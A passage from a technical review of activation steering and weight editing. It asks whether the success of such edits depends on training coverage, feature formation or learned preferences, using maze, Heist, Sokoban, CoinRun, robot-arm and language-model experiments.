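Grietzer's explanation fits two other observations. In some mazes but not others, subtracting the vector had almost the same effect as removing the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its position in the first maze. For example, one vector worked in a second maze that had a different layout but the cheese on the same square, and it did nothing in a third maze.

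The vector fails whenever the cheese is too far from where it was when the researchers computed the vector, even if the new position was common in training. This limit on transfer is therefore not due to training coverage, and it clearly fits the rival explanation that a vector works best on the kind of input used to build it.

Turner, who supervised the project, found a second vector by comparing a maze with a copy that had an extra corridor to the top-right corner. Adding this vector made the agent go all the way to the corner in mazes where it normally stopped short. The vector often transferred between mazes, though one from a very small maze drew the agent to the middle of a large one. Subtracting the vector did not make the agent avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

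The two operations that worked, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector, pushed the agent towards the corner, while the two that failed should have pulled it away. This may be because it is easier to push a policy towards what it did throughout training than away from it. Grietzer's explanation for the failure to increase cheese-seeking does not rely on this difference, but it does not cover the top-right vector.

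The result also varies between networks. Turner found that subtracting the cheese vector worked in nearly all of the other networks that went out of their way for cheese. In the n = 6 network, *adding* the vector increased cheese-seeking in at least one maze. The n = 5 network had almost the same training, so its failure to seek cheese more when the vector was added may be specific to that network.

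### How later layers lose track of distant cheese

The eleven channels track cheese across the whole maze, but the agent often ignores cheese far from the corner, probably because later layers ignore distant targets. Several findings support this explanation, but nobody has traced the whole computation.

One is the design of the network. Convolutional layers use the same filters everywhere, so a cheese detector that develops in the top-right corner also works in the bottom left. Each layer also passes information only a short distance. At the layer with the eleven channels, cheese in the top-left corner of the picture can affect only 25 of the 256 activations in each channel. In a large maze, the activations around cheese in the bottom left therefore can't depend on anything near the top-right corner. If the network treats cheese differently according to its distance from the corner, most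 of that has to happen in later layers.

The edit puts a very strong signal into the channel at the target square, but the agent still often fails to go there. The signal must therefore lose its influence after the edited layer.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) looks at the same network's last convolutional layer, where many channels seem to indicate a direction. When the activations of channel 121 have a large sum, the agent goes up. The study tested the agent in 25-by-25 mazes, at decision squares where this sum was above 30. When the cheese was in the training block, up was the way to the cheese and the agent went up in 99.5% of 1,000 mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up in 95% of 1,000 mazes, but up was the way to the cheese in only 34.7% and the way to the corner in 60.4%. The comparison is not quite fair, because decision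 squares tend to be closer to the cheese when it is in the training block. Even so, when the cheese was outside the block, the channel indicated the way to the corner more often than the way to the cheese.

To check that channel 121 affects behaviour, the researchers set it to zero in 1,000 mazes, each 15 by 15 with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% without the change. The change helped in 15.7% of the mazes and hurt in 3.5%.

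Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe similar behaviour in a network from the same family. They used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of a picture influences the output. In a maze with cheese in the bottom left, the cheese had little influence, and the agent went right with a probability of 69%. When they put the agent in the top-right corner of such a maze, it had a less than 10% probability of moving left, towards the cheese. These are single mazes, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

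### Is coverage the explanation?

The coverage hypothesis is about regions with the same baseline, but the squares in this study have different baselines. The unmodified agent already tends to walk to the top-right corner. A square's score is based on the moves needed to reach it, not on whether the agent would stop there, so squares on the route to that corner score highly before any edit.

Mini and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the score after the edit by the score before it. The average ratio was above 1 at every distance, so on average the edit helped even far from the route. The ratio peaked at about 5 for squares near the route and then fell with distance.

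This fall is hard to explain by the baseline alone. If the edit added a constant 2 to the log-odds of each correct move, as in the model of Bigelow and colleagues, the ratio would be larger for moves that were less probable to begin with:

| Probability before | Probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 45% | 4.5 |
| 2% | 13% | 6.6 |

The baseline tends to fall with distance from the route, so a constant push should make the ratio rise with distance. The ratio falls instead, so the edit probably pushes less strongly towards distant squares. This evidence is only suggestive, because a few extreme values can dominate an average of ratios.

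The push could be weaker far from the route because those squares are also far from the start, rather than because of coverage. The route begins at the start, so a square 25 steps off the route is at least 25 steps from where the agent begins. Real cheese attracts the agent less when the path to it is longer, and the same is probably true of the edit. The published analysis does not compare squares at equal distances from the start but different distances from the route, which would separate the two effects.

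A square next to the start can be on the route and yet be about as far from the old reward as possible. Its coverage is high if coverage means how often the agent was there, but zero if it means how often cheese was there. The plot groups this square with squares right beside the old reward, so it can't show which kind of coverage matters. Distance from the reward alone doesn't explain the guesses for the largest mazes. The top-left and bottom-right corners are equally far from the top-right corner in a straight line, but the guesses were 50% and 14%.

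Coverage also depends on whether one measures position in the maze or in the picture. The pictures are all the same size, and a smaller maze sits in the middle with walls around it. In a 13-by-13 maze, the top-right block is six squares in from the edges of the picture, so cheese often appeared in that part of the picture during training. In a 25-by-25 maze, the same part of the picture is some way from the maze's corner, and cheese never appeared there. Channel 55 is a map of the picture, so the relevant coverage for an edit to that channel may be coverage of the picture.

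The strength of the edit could be another factor, because the researchers chose it by trying values on one maze, and distant squares might need a different value. A stronger signal alone is unlikely to be enough, since setting one channel to +5.5 worked less well than setting eleven to +1.0. But nobody has reported the best strength for each distance, so poor tuning could explain some of the fall.

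Of the three senses of coverage, signal fits the results best. In training, the paths to the cheese and to the corner almost always separated inside the five-by-five block, so the choice between them affected the reward only there. Everywhere else, an agent heading for the corner made the same moves as one heading for the cheese, so training favoured neither goal. This would explain why the agent reliably goes for cheese near the corner and often ignores it elsewhere. The network with n = 15 is harder to explain this way, because its agent was also less likely to reach cheese farther from the corner, even though the choice must have mattered over a much larger area. If this explanation is right, the effect should be weaker in that network, but the researchers warn that the sizes of their regression coefficients are unreliable, so comparing the coefficients cannot settle whether it is.

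Signal explains how the agent responds to cheese, and the edit works by imitating cheese. A reader of the informal write-up asked whether channel 55 just holds the agent's belief about where the cheese is, in which case the edit would deceive the agent without changing its goal. Mini and colleagues replied that they count changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is as a way of redirecting its cheese-seeking. On either description, the edit is unlikely to work much better than real cheese. The agent often ignores real cheese far from the corner, so it should ignore imitation cheese there too. If the success rate with real cheese is the highest possible, the edit may achieve the same share of that maximum at every distance, even though its own success rate falls as distance grows.

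Methods that do not imitate cheese may have different limits. Setting channel 121 to zero raised the success rate by 12 percentage points with cheese in the bottom-right corner, well outside the training block. It worked by removing part of the push towards the old reward. An overseer who tried only the edit to channel 55 might conclude that the agent is hard to control in that part of the maze, when the problem is partly the choice of method. Running several methods on all fifteen networks would help separate the effects of training from those of method, because the networks share a design and differ in where the cheese appeared.

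## Whether other game-playing agents show the same pattern

The maze network was hard to redirect to squares far from its old reward, perhaps because training covered those squares badly or because the edit could not overcome the agent's strong tendency to go to the corner. Studies of two other games, Heist and Sokoban, help distinguish these explanations, as do some recent experiments on robots.

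### An agent that collects keys in a fixed order

In Heist, an agent crosses a maze to reach a gem. Up to three locked doors block the way, and the agent has to collect a blue key, then a green one, then a red one to open them. For a University of Cape Town master's thesis, summarised in 2026, a student trained a network with five convolutional layers on this game for about 800 million steps, by which point it almost always reached the gem.

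The author then put the agent in cross-shaped mazes with no locks and with one object (a key or the gem) in each of the four arms. The agent collected the blue key first in 93% of runs, although it could have gone straight to the gem, the only object that earns a reward.

To steer the agent, the author added the same number, called an offset, to every activation in a layer. Nothing about the offset refers to a particular object, and the author found useful values by trying many. The best results varied a lot between objects and layers:

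| Layer | Object | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Green key | 94% |
| Fourth | Red key | 52% |
| Fourth | Gem | 3% |
| Second | Red key | 75% |
| Second | Gem | 12% |
| First | Gem | 50% |

Such a crude edit can work because the same channels respond to all four objects, at different levels, instead of each object having its own channel. Strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze where the agent still has to go, and they rise towards zero as it collects objects. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end. The author calls this mechanism spatial gating.

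A positive offset therefore makes the activations look like those of a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. In the fourth layer, an offset of +4.8 sent the agent to the green key. But sending it to the red key took a negative offset of −5.8 in the same layer. Spatial gating does not explain this, and the author is unsure why it worked.

### Why the red key and the gem are harder to select

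The author's explanation for the red key is that it was always the last key in training, so the network learned the strongest preference against collecting it first. The gem shows how this preference explanation differs from one based on coverage. The gem is in every level and provides all the reward, so it has the best coverage in both frequency and signal. It also comes last in the order. If coverage decided how easily the agent could be sent to an object, the gem should have been the easiest target, but in the second and fourth layers it was the hardest.

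Edits at the first layer complicate this, because they sent the agent to the gem in half of the runs. The author suggests that an edit this early acts before the network combines its information about the targets, and so bypasses the learned order. Whatever the reason, if the difficulty of a target depends this much on the layer, training alone does not determine it.

The baseline could also account for some of the difference between green and red. The agent went to something other than the blue key in only 7% of unsteered runs. Suppose it went to the green key first in 5% of runs and to the red key in 0.4% (invented numbers). The increase in log-odds that raises green from 5% to 94% would raise red from 0.4% to only 54%, which is close to the 52% in the fourth layer. The offset experiment cannot separate a preference against the red key from a low baseline for it, because the two are largely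 the same thing.

### Removing the alternatives

Another edit in the same study gives clearer evidence. The author zeroed the activations in the parts of the network's internal map that corresponded to three of the maze's four arms. The maze itself did not change, and the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the remaining arm in every test. When the author shuffled the objects between arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough.

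This suggests that the agent could already reach the less favoured objects but was usually drawn to the others instead. Weakening the rival behaviour worked better than strengthening the desired one, as with channel 121 in the maze network.

Zero is also an ordinary value for these activations, whereas most edits meant to attract the agent used unusual values. In one experiment, the author set a single channel at a single location to various values and recorded where the agent went. Different values drew it to different objects, but most of the successful ones were above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. Later layers had rarely or never received such values in training, so their response is weak evidence of how well training covered the target. The cheese edit in the maze network has the same problem, because it was also far stronger than a normal signal.

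The Heist results come from one small network, mostly at one point in its training. Spatial gating also appeared at other points, but the roles of individual channels drifted.

### Making a Sokoban agent take the longer route

In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. It can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for plans inside an agent that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of its rules.

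Linear probes are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. The agent's network has 32 activations for each square in each of its three layers. One set of probes used these to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. Each probe chose between up, down, left, right and never. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the activations contained information about future moves that was hard to read directly from the position.

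A probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer, and this list can also serve as a steering vector. Adding the "never" vector at a square makes the activations there look as if the agent will never use that square. Bush and colleagues built levels in which either the agent or a box could take a short route or a long one. They added "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. The unmodified agent takes the short route, so an edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with vectors of similar size from untrained, random probes:

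| Layer | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most cases, and their success varied widely from one random probe to another. Apparently, disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent take the other one. The trained probes' high success rates therefore overstate how much the content of the plan mattered.

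These results weaken the idea that the baseline explains everything. The agent almost never took the long route without an edit, but with the right vector it did so in up to 98.8% of cases. A strong enough edit in a direction the network uses can overcome a low baseline.

These results are weaker evidence about coverage. Every push of a box is also a step by the agent, so steps were at least as common in training as pushes. If frequency determined control, the agent's route should be easier to change than the box's. The agent's route does have the higher success rate in every layer, but not the larger gain over random vectors. In the third layer, that gain is 71 points for the agent's route and about 77 for the box's. Moving a box is also harder, because the agent has to walk around it to change its direction. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network plans the two kinds of route differently,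 since leaving out the "never" vectors hurt the agent edits much more than the box edits.

### Levels the agent could not solve, and stages of training

Bush and colleagues also built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter. The unmodified agent solved none of them. When they made it stand still for a few steps first, which gave the network more time to compute, it solved the vast majority. The agent was therefore capable of solving most of these levels, although a baseline measured only from its normal behaviour would have been zero.

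Edits could replace the extra time in some of these levels. Editing the second layer to represent that the agent would step into the corridor worked well. An edit representing that the box would move out of the way did no better than random vectors in that layer. In the third layer, however, the box edit worked much better than the agent edit. The same levels therefore look easy or hard to control depending on the layer and the edit. Someone comparing two regions with only one edit in one layer could easily mistake this for a difference in coverage.

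Bush and colleagues saved the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. The probes improved quickly early on, at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. Testing the edits on these saved versions might have provided a more direct test, but the researchers tested them only on the finished agent. The network may therefore represent a plan well before an edit to that plan can change its behaviour.

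The probes also detected plans in levels with five or six boxes, although every training level had four. This is evidence that the representation carries over to new conditions, but Bush and colleagues did not try to redirect the agent in those levels.

### A goal can be common in training and still resist steering

*Searching for Goals* describes a similar attempt in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent had about 5 million weights and trained for a billion steps. Linear probes could predict which goal it would pursue next, but probes given only the game state did just as well, since the best next goal was usually obvious. Using the probe weights as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

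Most of these goals earned rewards in training, so thorough training does not guarantee that this kind of steering will work. Success also depends on whether the network stores the goal in a form that the vector can change. The probes in Sokoban detected something the network had computed, while those in Craftax may have detected only what was already visible in the game.

Changing weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent on a single goal, such as killing cows, and copied into the original agent the weights that had changed most. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to match the retrained copies. But the method needs further training on each new goal, so it doesn't show that the original agent could have been redirected without that training. Nearly all the goals tested had also earned rewards in the original agent's training, and it is unclear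 whether the method would work for arbitrary goals.

### Robots in scenes they were not trained on

Experiments on robots compare trained and untrained conditions more directly. Most use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return movements for a robot arm. Developers usually adapt these models to a set of tasks using recorded demonstrations.

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, recorded a model's activations at the words of the instruction and averaged them for each task. With a blank instruction, adding this average back made the model perform the task. Li then tried new tasks that combined the start of one trained task with the end of another, by gradually replacing the first average with the second. The two columns are two groups of tasks:

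| Condition | Goal tasks | Spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks, blank instruction | 16% | 23% |
| Trained tasks, blank instruction, steered | 82% | 81% |
| New combinations, written instruction | 2% | 16% |
| New combinations, written instruction, steered | 85% | 81% |
| New combinations, blank instruction, steered | 33% | 18% |

Steering was about as successful on new combinations with a written instruction as on trained tasks with a blank one. When the instruction was blank for both, steering did far worse on the new combinations. This is some of the best evidence that steering works better on trained behaviour, but the comparison is not clean, because blending two averages over time is more delicate than adding one. Switching from the first task's instruction to the second's halfway through, without changing the activations, also raised success on the new combinations from 9%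 to 69%.

The parts of these new tasks were all familiar, including the places where the arm had to pick things up and put them down. When Li moved objects to places where they had never been in training, all four unsteered models failed every time, sending their arms to the old places.

Steering can produce the same behaviour. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them during another. One model followed the movements of the recorded task in 99.6% of cases. In tests on a real robot, they moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres and the arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, so the edit determined which movement the arm made but did not adapt it to the new scene.

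Grant and colleagues also varied the training data directly. They adapted a model with 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations, keeping the number of training steps the same so that the variety of examples changed but the amount of training did not. Baseline performance stayed at 97 or 98%, and the inserted activations redirected the model in all 54 trials at every data size.

This comparison matches the baselines and changes coverage in one sense, as a test of the coverage hypothesis should, but the result can't settle much. If every trial succeeds, more variety can't raise the success rate. The measure was also lenient, since shuffled activations counted as redirecting the model in 70 to 83% of trials. In a separate experiment, replacing a quarter of the original signal redirected the model in 4 of 35 trials, and replacing half redirected it in 34. An edit of intermediate strength would be more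 informative because it could show a difference.

### Steering can work well outside the training data

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, tested only conditions that were absent from a model's task-specific training, such as new backgrounds and new positions for objects. They trained classifiers to distinguish the activations of successful and failed attempts and used the classifier weights as steering vectors. Over 15 tasks, steering raised the average success rate from 44.4% to 66.2%, while a random vector had no benefit. Tasks with similar baselines responded very differently:

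| Task in an untrained condition | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Put bowl on plate, new scene | 32.7% | 96.7% |
| Put butter in basket, new positions | 32.0% | 43.3% |
| Put milk in basket, new scene | 19.3% | 72.7% |
| Put bowl next to ramekin on plate, new scene | 22.0% | 33.3% |

These differences seem to depend on the kind of mistake. Neither the baseline nor a simple division into trained and untrained conditions explains them. A vector from one bowl task raised success on another from 62% to 86%, and in both tasks the arm tended to grasp the bowl badly. But a vector that corrected a confusion between soup and butter did not help with a confusion between soup and salad dressing.

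Lei and colleagues chose tasks with baseline success rates between about 10 and 85%, because they needed examples of both success and failure. They left out kinds of change where the model almost always failed. Their results therefore show that steering can make an unreliable ability more reliable, but not that it can create a missing one.

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) reports a similar success with a robot that navigates by following instructions. Changing how the images looked reduced how often the navigation model wrote out its reasoning, from 12% of cases to 3%. A vector computed from ordinary simulated images raised this to between 20% and 100%, depending on the setting, while random vectors left it at 3% or less. On a real robot, the same kind of edit corrected 59.3% of failures. The vector clearly worked on unfamiliar images, but without the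 same test on familiar ones, it is unknown whether its effect was weaker there.

### Telling weak coverage from a strong preference

One way to separate the two explanations is to remove the competing behaviour or give the policy more time, and see whether the desired behaviour appears. If it does, the policy already had the ability. The desired behaviour appeared in the Heist agent when the author zeroed the other arms, and in the Sokoban agent when it had time to think. A strong preference or acting too soon explains these failures better than a gap in training. The Heist offsets and the original maze heatmap don't support this conclusion, because a weak ability and a strong competing behaviour would both lower the success rate.

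*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) comes closer to comparing data coverage and a policy's preferences directly. It adjusts a fixed policy for a simulated running robot towards new goals. Some goals fit the recorded training data, some go beyond it, and one is to run backwards. Goals that fit the data improved the estimated results, while running backwards made them worse with every method tested. The paper concludes that whether a goal contradicts the policy's usual direction matters more than how extreme the goal is. But running backwards also had little support in the data, so either coverage or preference could explain why it failed.

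A cleaner design would give the policy equal practice at two behaviours without teaching it to prefer either. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses a small grid world with two routes to the same goal. Training rewards only reaching the goal, and the researchers introduce a preference between the routes afterwards. They build the comparison steering vectors from successful runs along each route, so that the vectors don't confuse taking a route with succeeding. This setup could test the effect of coverage if the researchers varied how often each route appeared in training while keeping the baseline choice even.

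## How frequent and varied training builds the features that edits act on

Steering with probe weights may have failed in Craftax because the network had no internal record of its goal for a vector to change. This suggests that training can affect control in a second way, besides giving a signal for choosing one action over another. Edits act on features, which are properties of the input that the network's activations track, such as whether an obstacle is ahead. Training must build a feature before anyone can edit it, and may do so only for things that appear often enough or in enough different forms.

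### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

Another study of the platform game CoinRun gave an early demonstration in 2020. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on randomly generated levels for about 2 billion steps, until it failed only about one level in 200. The network chooses actions and estimates its chance of reaching the coin. The researchers used a few thousand frames of play to calculate how much each activation in the third convolutional layer raised or lowered that estimate. They then summarised these contributions as a small number of directions, each a weighted combination of the layer's 32 channels. Several directions matched objects in the game, including buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left.

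To blind the agent to buzzsaws, they removed the buzzsaw direction v from the layer's activations h:

```
h′  =  h − v (v·h)/(v·v)
```

For example, with two channels and v = (1, 0), the activations (3, 2) become (0, 2). The researchers built this subtraction into the next layer's weights, making it a weight edit. Each direction was close to a single channel, so the edit was roughly the same as deleting the weights applied to that channel.

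They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it hit when it failed:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

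The buzzsaw edit hardly changed the other failure rates. The enemy edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, but this may not be a side effect, because enemies can turn around.

Making the buzzsaws invisible shows the effect of complete blindness to them. The edit achieved (12.76 − 0.37)/(32.20 − 0.37), or 39%, of that effect. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% at most before it began to harm other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The edit also only impaired the agent, which is probably easier than redirecting it.

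### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers found clear features mainly in the third layer, and only after training on many levels. That layer represents objects, and CoinRun randomises their arrangement but hardly varies the graphics or rules. This led the researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that a network will usually form interpretable features for the aspects of its environment that vary enough in training, and not for those that hardly vary. A network that sees only a few arrangements can memorise them, but one that keeps seeing new arrangements has to recognise the objects. The researchers accept that variety alone may not be enough, because the feature must also be useful to the network.

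To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the agent's estimate of success made sense. The averages were:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
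| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so poor play doesn't explain why some had few interpretable features. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each level, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects, so it may have had no buzzsaw detector for an edit to remove.

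The scores are subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could also partly guess the number of training levels from the graphs they saw, and they stopped once the trend looked clear. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The researchers reported weight edits only for the agent with the most varied training, so the experiment shows that variety helps people recognise features, but not whether it makes edits work better. A feature could be easy to edit even if nobody can say what it represents.

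Variety may also have little effect where the task does not require it. The researchers retrained a CoinRun agent with randomly generated graphics, hoping that a standard technique for visualising features would start to work, but the technique still produced only clouds of colour. They suspect that CoinRun requires so little visual ability that the network can rely on shortcuts.

### An edit for facts in language models

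Language models allow a more direct test because some developers publish their training text, so researchers can count how often a fact appears and compare that count with how well an edit works. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) provides a suitable edit. It describes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Miles Davis, "plays the instrument" and trumpet.

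Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be its activations at the end of the name in a middle layer, and o the activations in the last layer, from which it gets the next word. Many nonlinear steps separate s from o. For some relations, however, one simple formula is a good approximation for most subjects:

```
o  ≈  β W s + b
```

This formula is a linear relational embedding. The same W and b have to work for every musician, not just Miles Davis. W is a table of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, averaged over eight example facts. The vector b is a constant for the relation, and the number β corrects W, which tends to underestimate the size of changes.

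The formula can also run backwards. To make the model answer "guitar", the researchers take the last-layer activations o′ for a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and calculate how s would have to change, with β set to 1:

```
Δs  =  W⁻¹ (o′ − o)
```

For example, if W doubles the first of two activations and leaves the second alone, changing o from (2, 0) to (0, 1) requires changing s by (−1, 1). In practice, they use an approximate inverse that ignores directions in which W has little effect. They add Δs to the activations and run the rest of the network as usual. The causality score is the share of such edits that change the answer as intended. These edits count as steering, although Δs differs from one pair of facts to another.

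Hernandez and colleagues also measured faithfulness, which is how often the formula's answer matches the unedited model's. The two matched for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations tested. But *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) points out that faithfulness can be misleadingly high when the model and the formula both keep giving the same default answer. Causality is a better measure of control because the edit has to change the answer.

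### How often a fact appears in training

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured causality for 25 factual relations in three models and counted how often each relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training data. For the two OLMo models, whose training data is public, they searched about 2 trillion tokens and counted each time both terms appeared in the same training sequence. For GPT-J, they counted appearances in the same document.

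Causality correlated strongly with the average number of times the subject and object appeared together (r = 0.82), and less strongly with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) appeared. Causality was nearly always over 0.9 once the average number of joint appearances passed about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to tell.

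The count seemed to matter more than the stage of training. Merullo and colleagues tested eight versions of each OLMo model, saved between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens into training. Relations that had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens were very likely to have high causality scores already.

A model can also answer correctly without representing a relation in a form that the edit can use. After seeing five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality was 44%. On average, a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times in the training data. The model could somehow retrieve these facts in a way that the linear formula did not capture.

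### What the correlation can show

With 25 relations, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.82 for joint appearances would run from about 0.63 to 0.92 if the relations were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because several relations share the same countries as subjects and so are not independent. The difference between 0.82 and the correlation of 0.66 for the subject alone is therefore only suggestive.

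Common relations differ from rare ones in more than frequency. Countries and their capitals often appear together, for example, but countries are also prominent subjects that appear in many kinds of text. Any of these properties could make the edit work better. Merullo and colleagues say they cannot draw causal conclusions without retraining models on different data. The results from earlier stages of training make general improvement a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out a relation's other properties, which stay the same throughout training.

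The counts are also averages over whole relations. All subjects in a relation share the same W, so what the model learned about famous musicians might help with a rarely mentioned one. An edit to a fact with 50 joint appearances will not necessarily fail, even if the threshold is 1,000. How popularity affects weight edits that target a single fact is a separate question.

The causality score partly addresses unequal baselines. Merullo and colleagues also calculated a strict version, in which an edit succeeds only if the new answer becomes the most probable one. Another answer is the most probable before the edit, so the baseline is zero for every relation. However, the new answers can still start with different probabilities. "Guitar" is plausible for almost any musician, but another person's mother is not a plausible answer for Prince William. The correlation of 0.82 also seems to use a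 more lenient version of the score.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 relations in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, and found weaker links with frequency. The formula's faithfulness correlated at 0.46 with how often the subject and object appeared together, 0.57 with how often the object appeared, and only 0.14 with how often the subject appeared. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because the study measured faithfulness instead of causality, used rank correlations and included different relations.

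The best predictor of the formula's faithfulness was a score that used no information about the relation. Rohweder and colleagues put each subject into the phrase "is known for" and estimated which words the subject's activations made the model ready to produce. The higher this estimate ranked the model's eventual answer, the more faithful the formula tended to be (correlation 0.74). In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. They favor the explanation that a linear formula works when the subject readily evokes the answer.

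That explanation is compatible with frequency having an effect. If "France" and "Paris" appear together in thousands of documents, training may build activations for "France" that readily lead to "Paris", and those activations may be why the edit works. If so, the activations should predict success better than the document counts do, since they are closer to the cause. The number of possible answers also matters. The formula did better than this score predicted on the gender of a name, which has only two possible answers, and worse on people's fathers, where nearly every answer is different.

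Frequency can be a poor predictor even when researchers have the complete training data. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) examined small models trained on SCAN, an artificial task that turns simple commands into sequences of actions. How often the parts of a command appeared, alone or together, was only weakly related to whether a model got the command right. The study measured correct answers rather than control, but it shows that simple counts can miss much of what determines how a model handles new combinations.

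### When steering starts to work during training

If edits depend on features that training has to build, steering should fail early in training and begin to work later. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, tested this on versions of CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved during training. They first gave each version a little training on dialogues so it could hold a conversation, then computed steering vectors for six emotions from differences in its activations between paired scenarios, such as someone cutting in line and someone receiving a compliment.

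The anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust took longer, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. As with the constellations, the model could express anger when prompted before a simple edit, here adding the vector, could make it do so.

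To explain this, She and colleagues measured how well the activations lined up with each steering vector. Before 48% of training was complete, the anger vector looked like noise. After 68%, it lined up strongly with the activations in the higher layers. Emotions that formed more distinct clusters tended to become steerable earlier. A second model, Amber, showed a similar pattern.

This explains what steering needs to work, but not why anger separates from other emotions before sadness does. Anger may be more common in the training data. If a concept needs a certain number of examples, one that appears half as often will take twice as long to reach that number. This would fit Merullo and colleagues' finding that the count matters more than the stage of training. But She and colleagues did not count how often each emotion appeared, so this explanation is untested.

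The differences could also come partly from the method. She and colleagues used the same strength and the same ten layers for every emotion, so an emotion that needs a different setting might seem to become steerable late. They also asked ChatGPT to rate each response for intensity, using the fully trained model's steered response as the example of a perfect score. This may favour later versions of the model, whose responses resemble the example in other ways.

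### Adding more of a concept to the training data

An experiment that changes the training data can give stronger evidence than a correlation. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B from scratch with different amounts of toxic text. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added enough posts from the forum 4chan to make up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained two models for each mixture.

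They then steered each model away from toxicity by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. An automated rater scored the toxicity of the responses from 0 to 100. On one set of prompts, the results were:

| Training data | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
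| 10% toxic text | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model, but with steering it was much less toxic. Strong steering removed 95% of its toxicity, compared with 52% of the clean model's.

The difference in baselines is too small to explain this. If we treat the scores as probabilities, strong steering lowered the clean model's log-odds by about 1.05. The same shift would have reduced the other model's score from 49.5 to about 26, but that score fell to 2.6. Steering had a larger effect on the model trained on more toxic text, as the coverage hypothesis predicts.

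Part of the difference could come from a stronger push on the model trained on toxic text, since strong steering raised its prediction error on ordinary text to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. But weak steering gave it a lower toxicity score than strong steering gave the clean model, with a prediction error of only 2.65. Steering could therefore make the model trained on toxic text less toxic than the clean model while doing less damage to its predictions.

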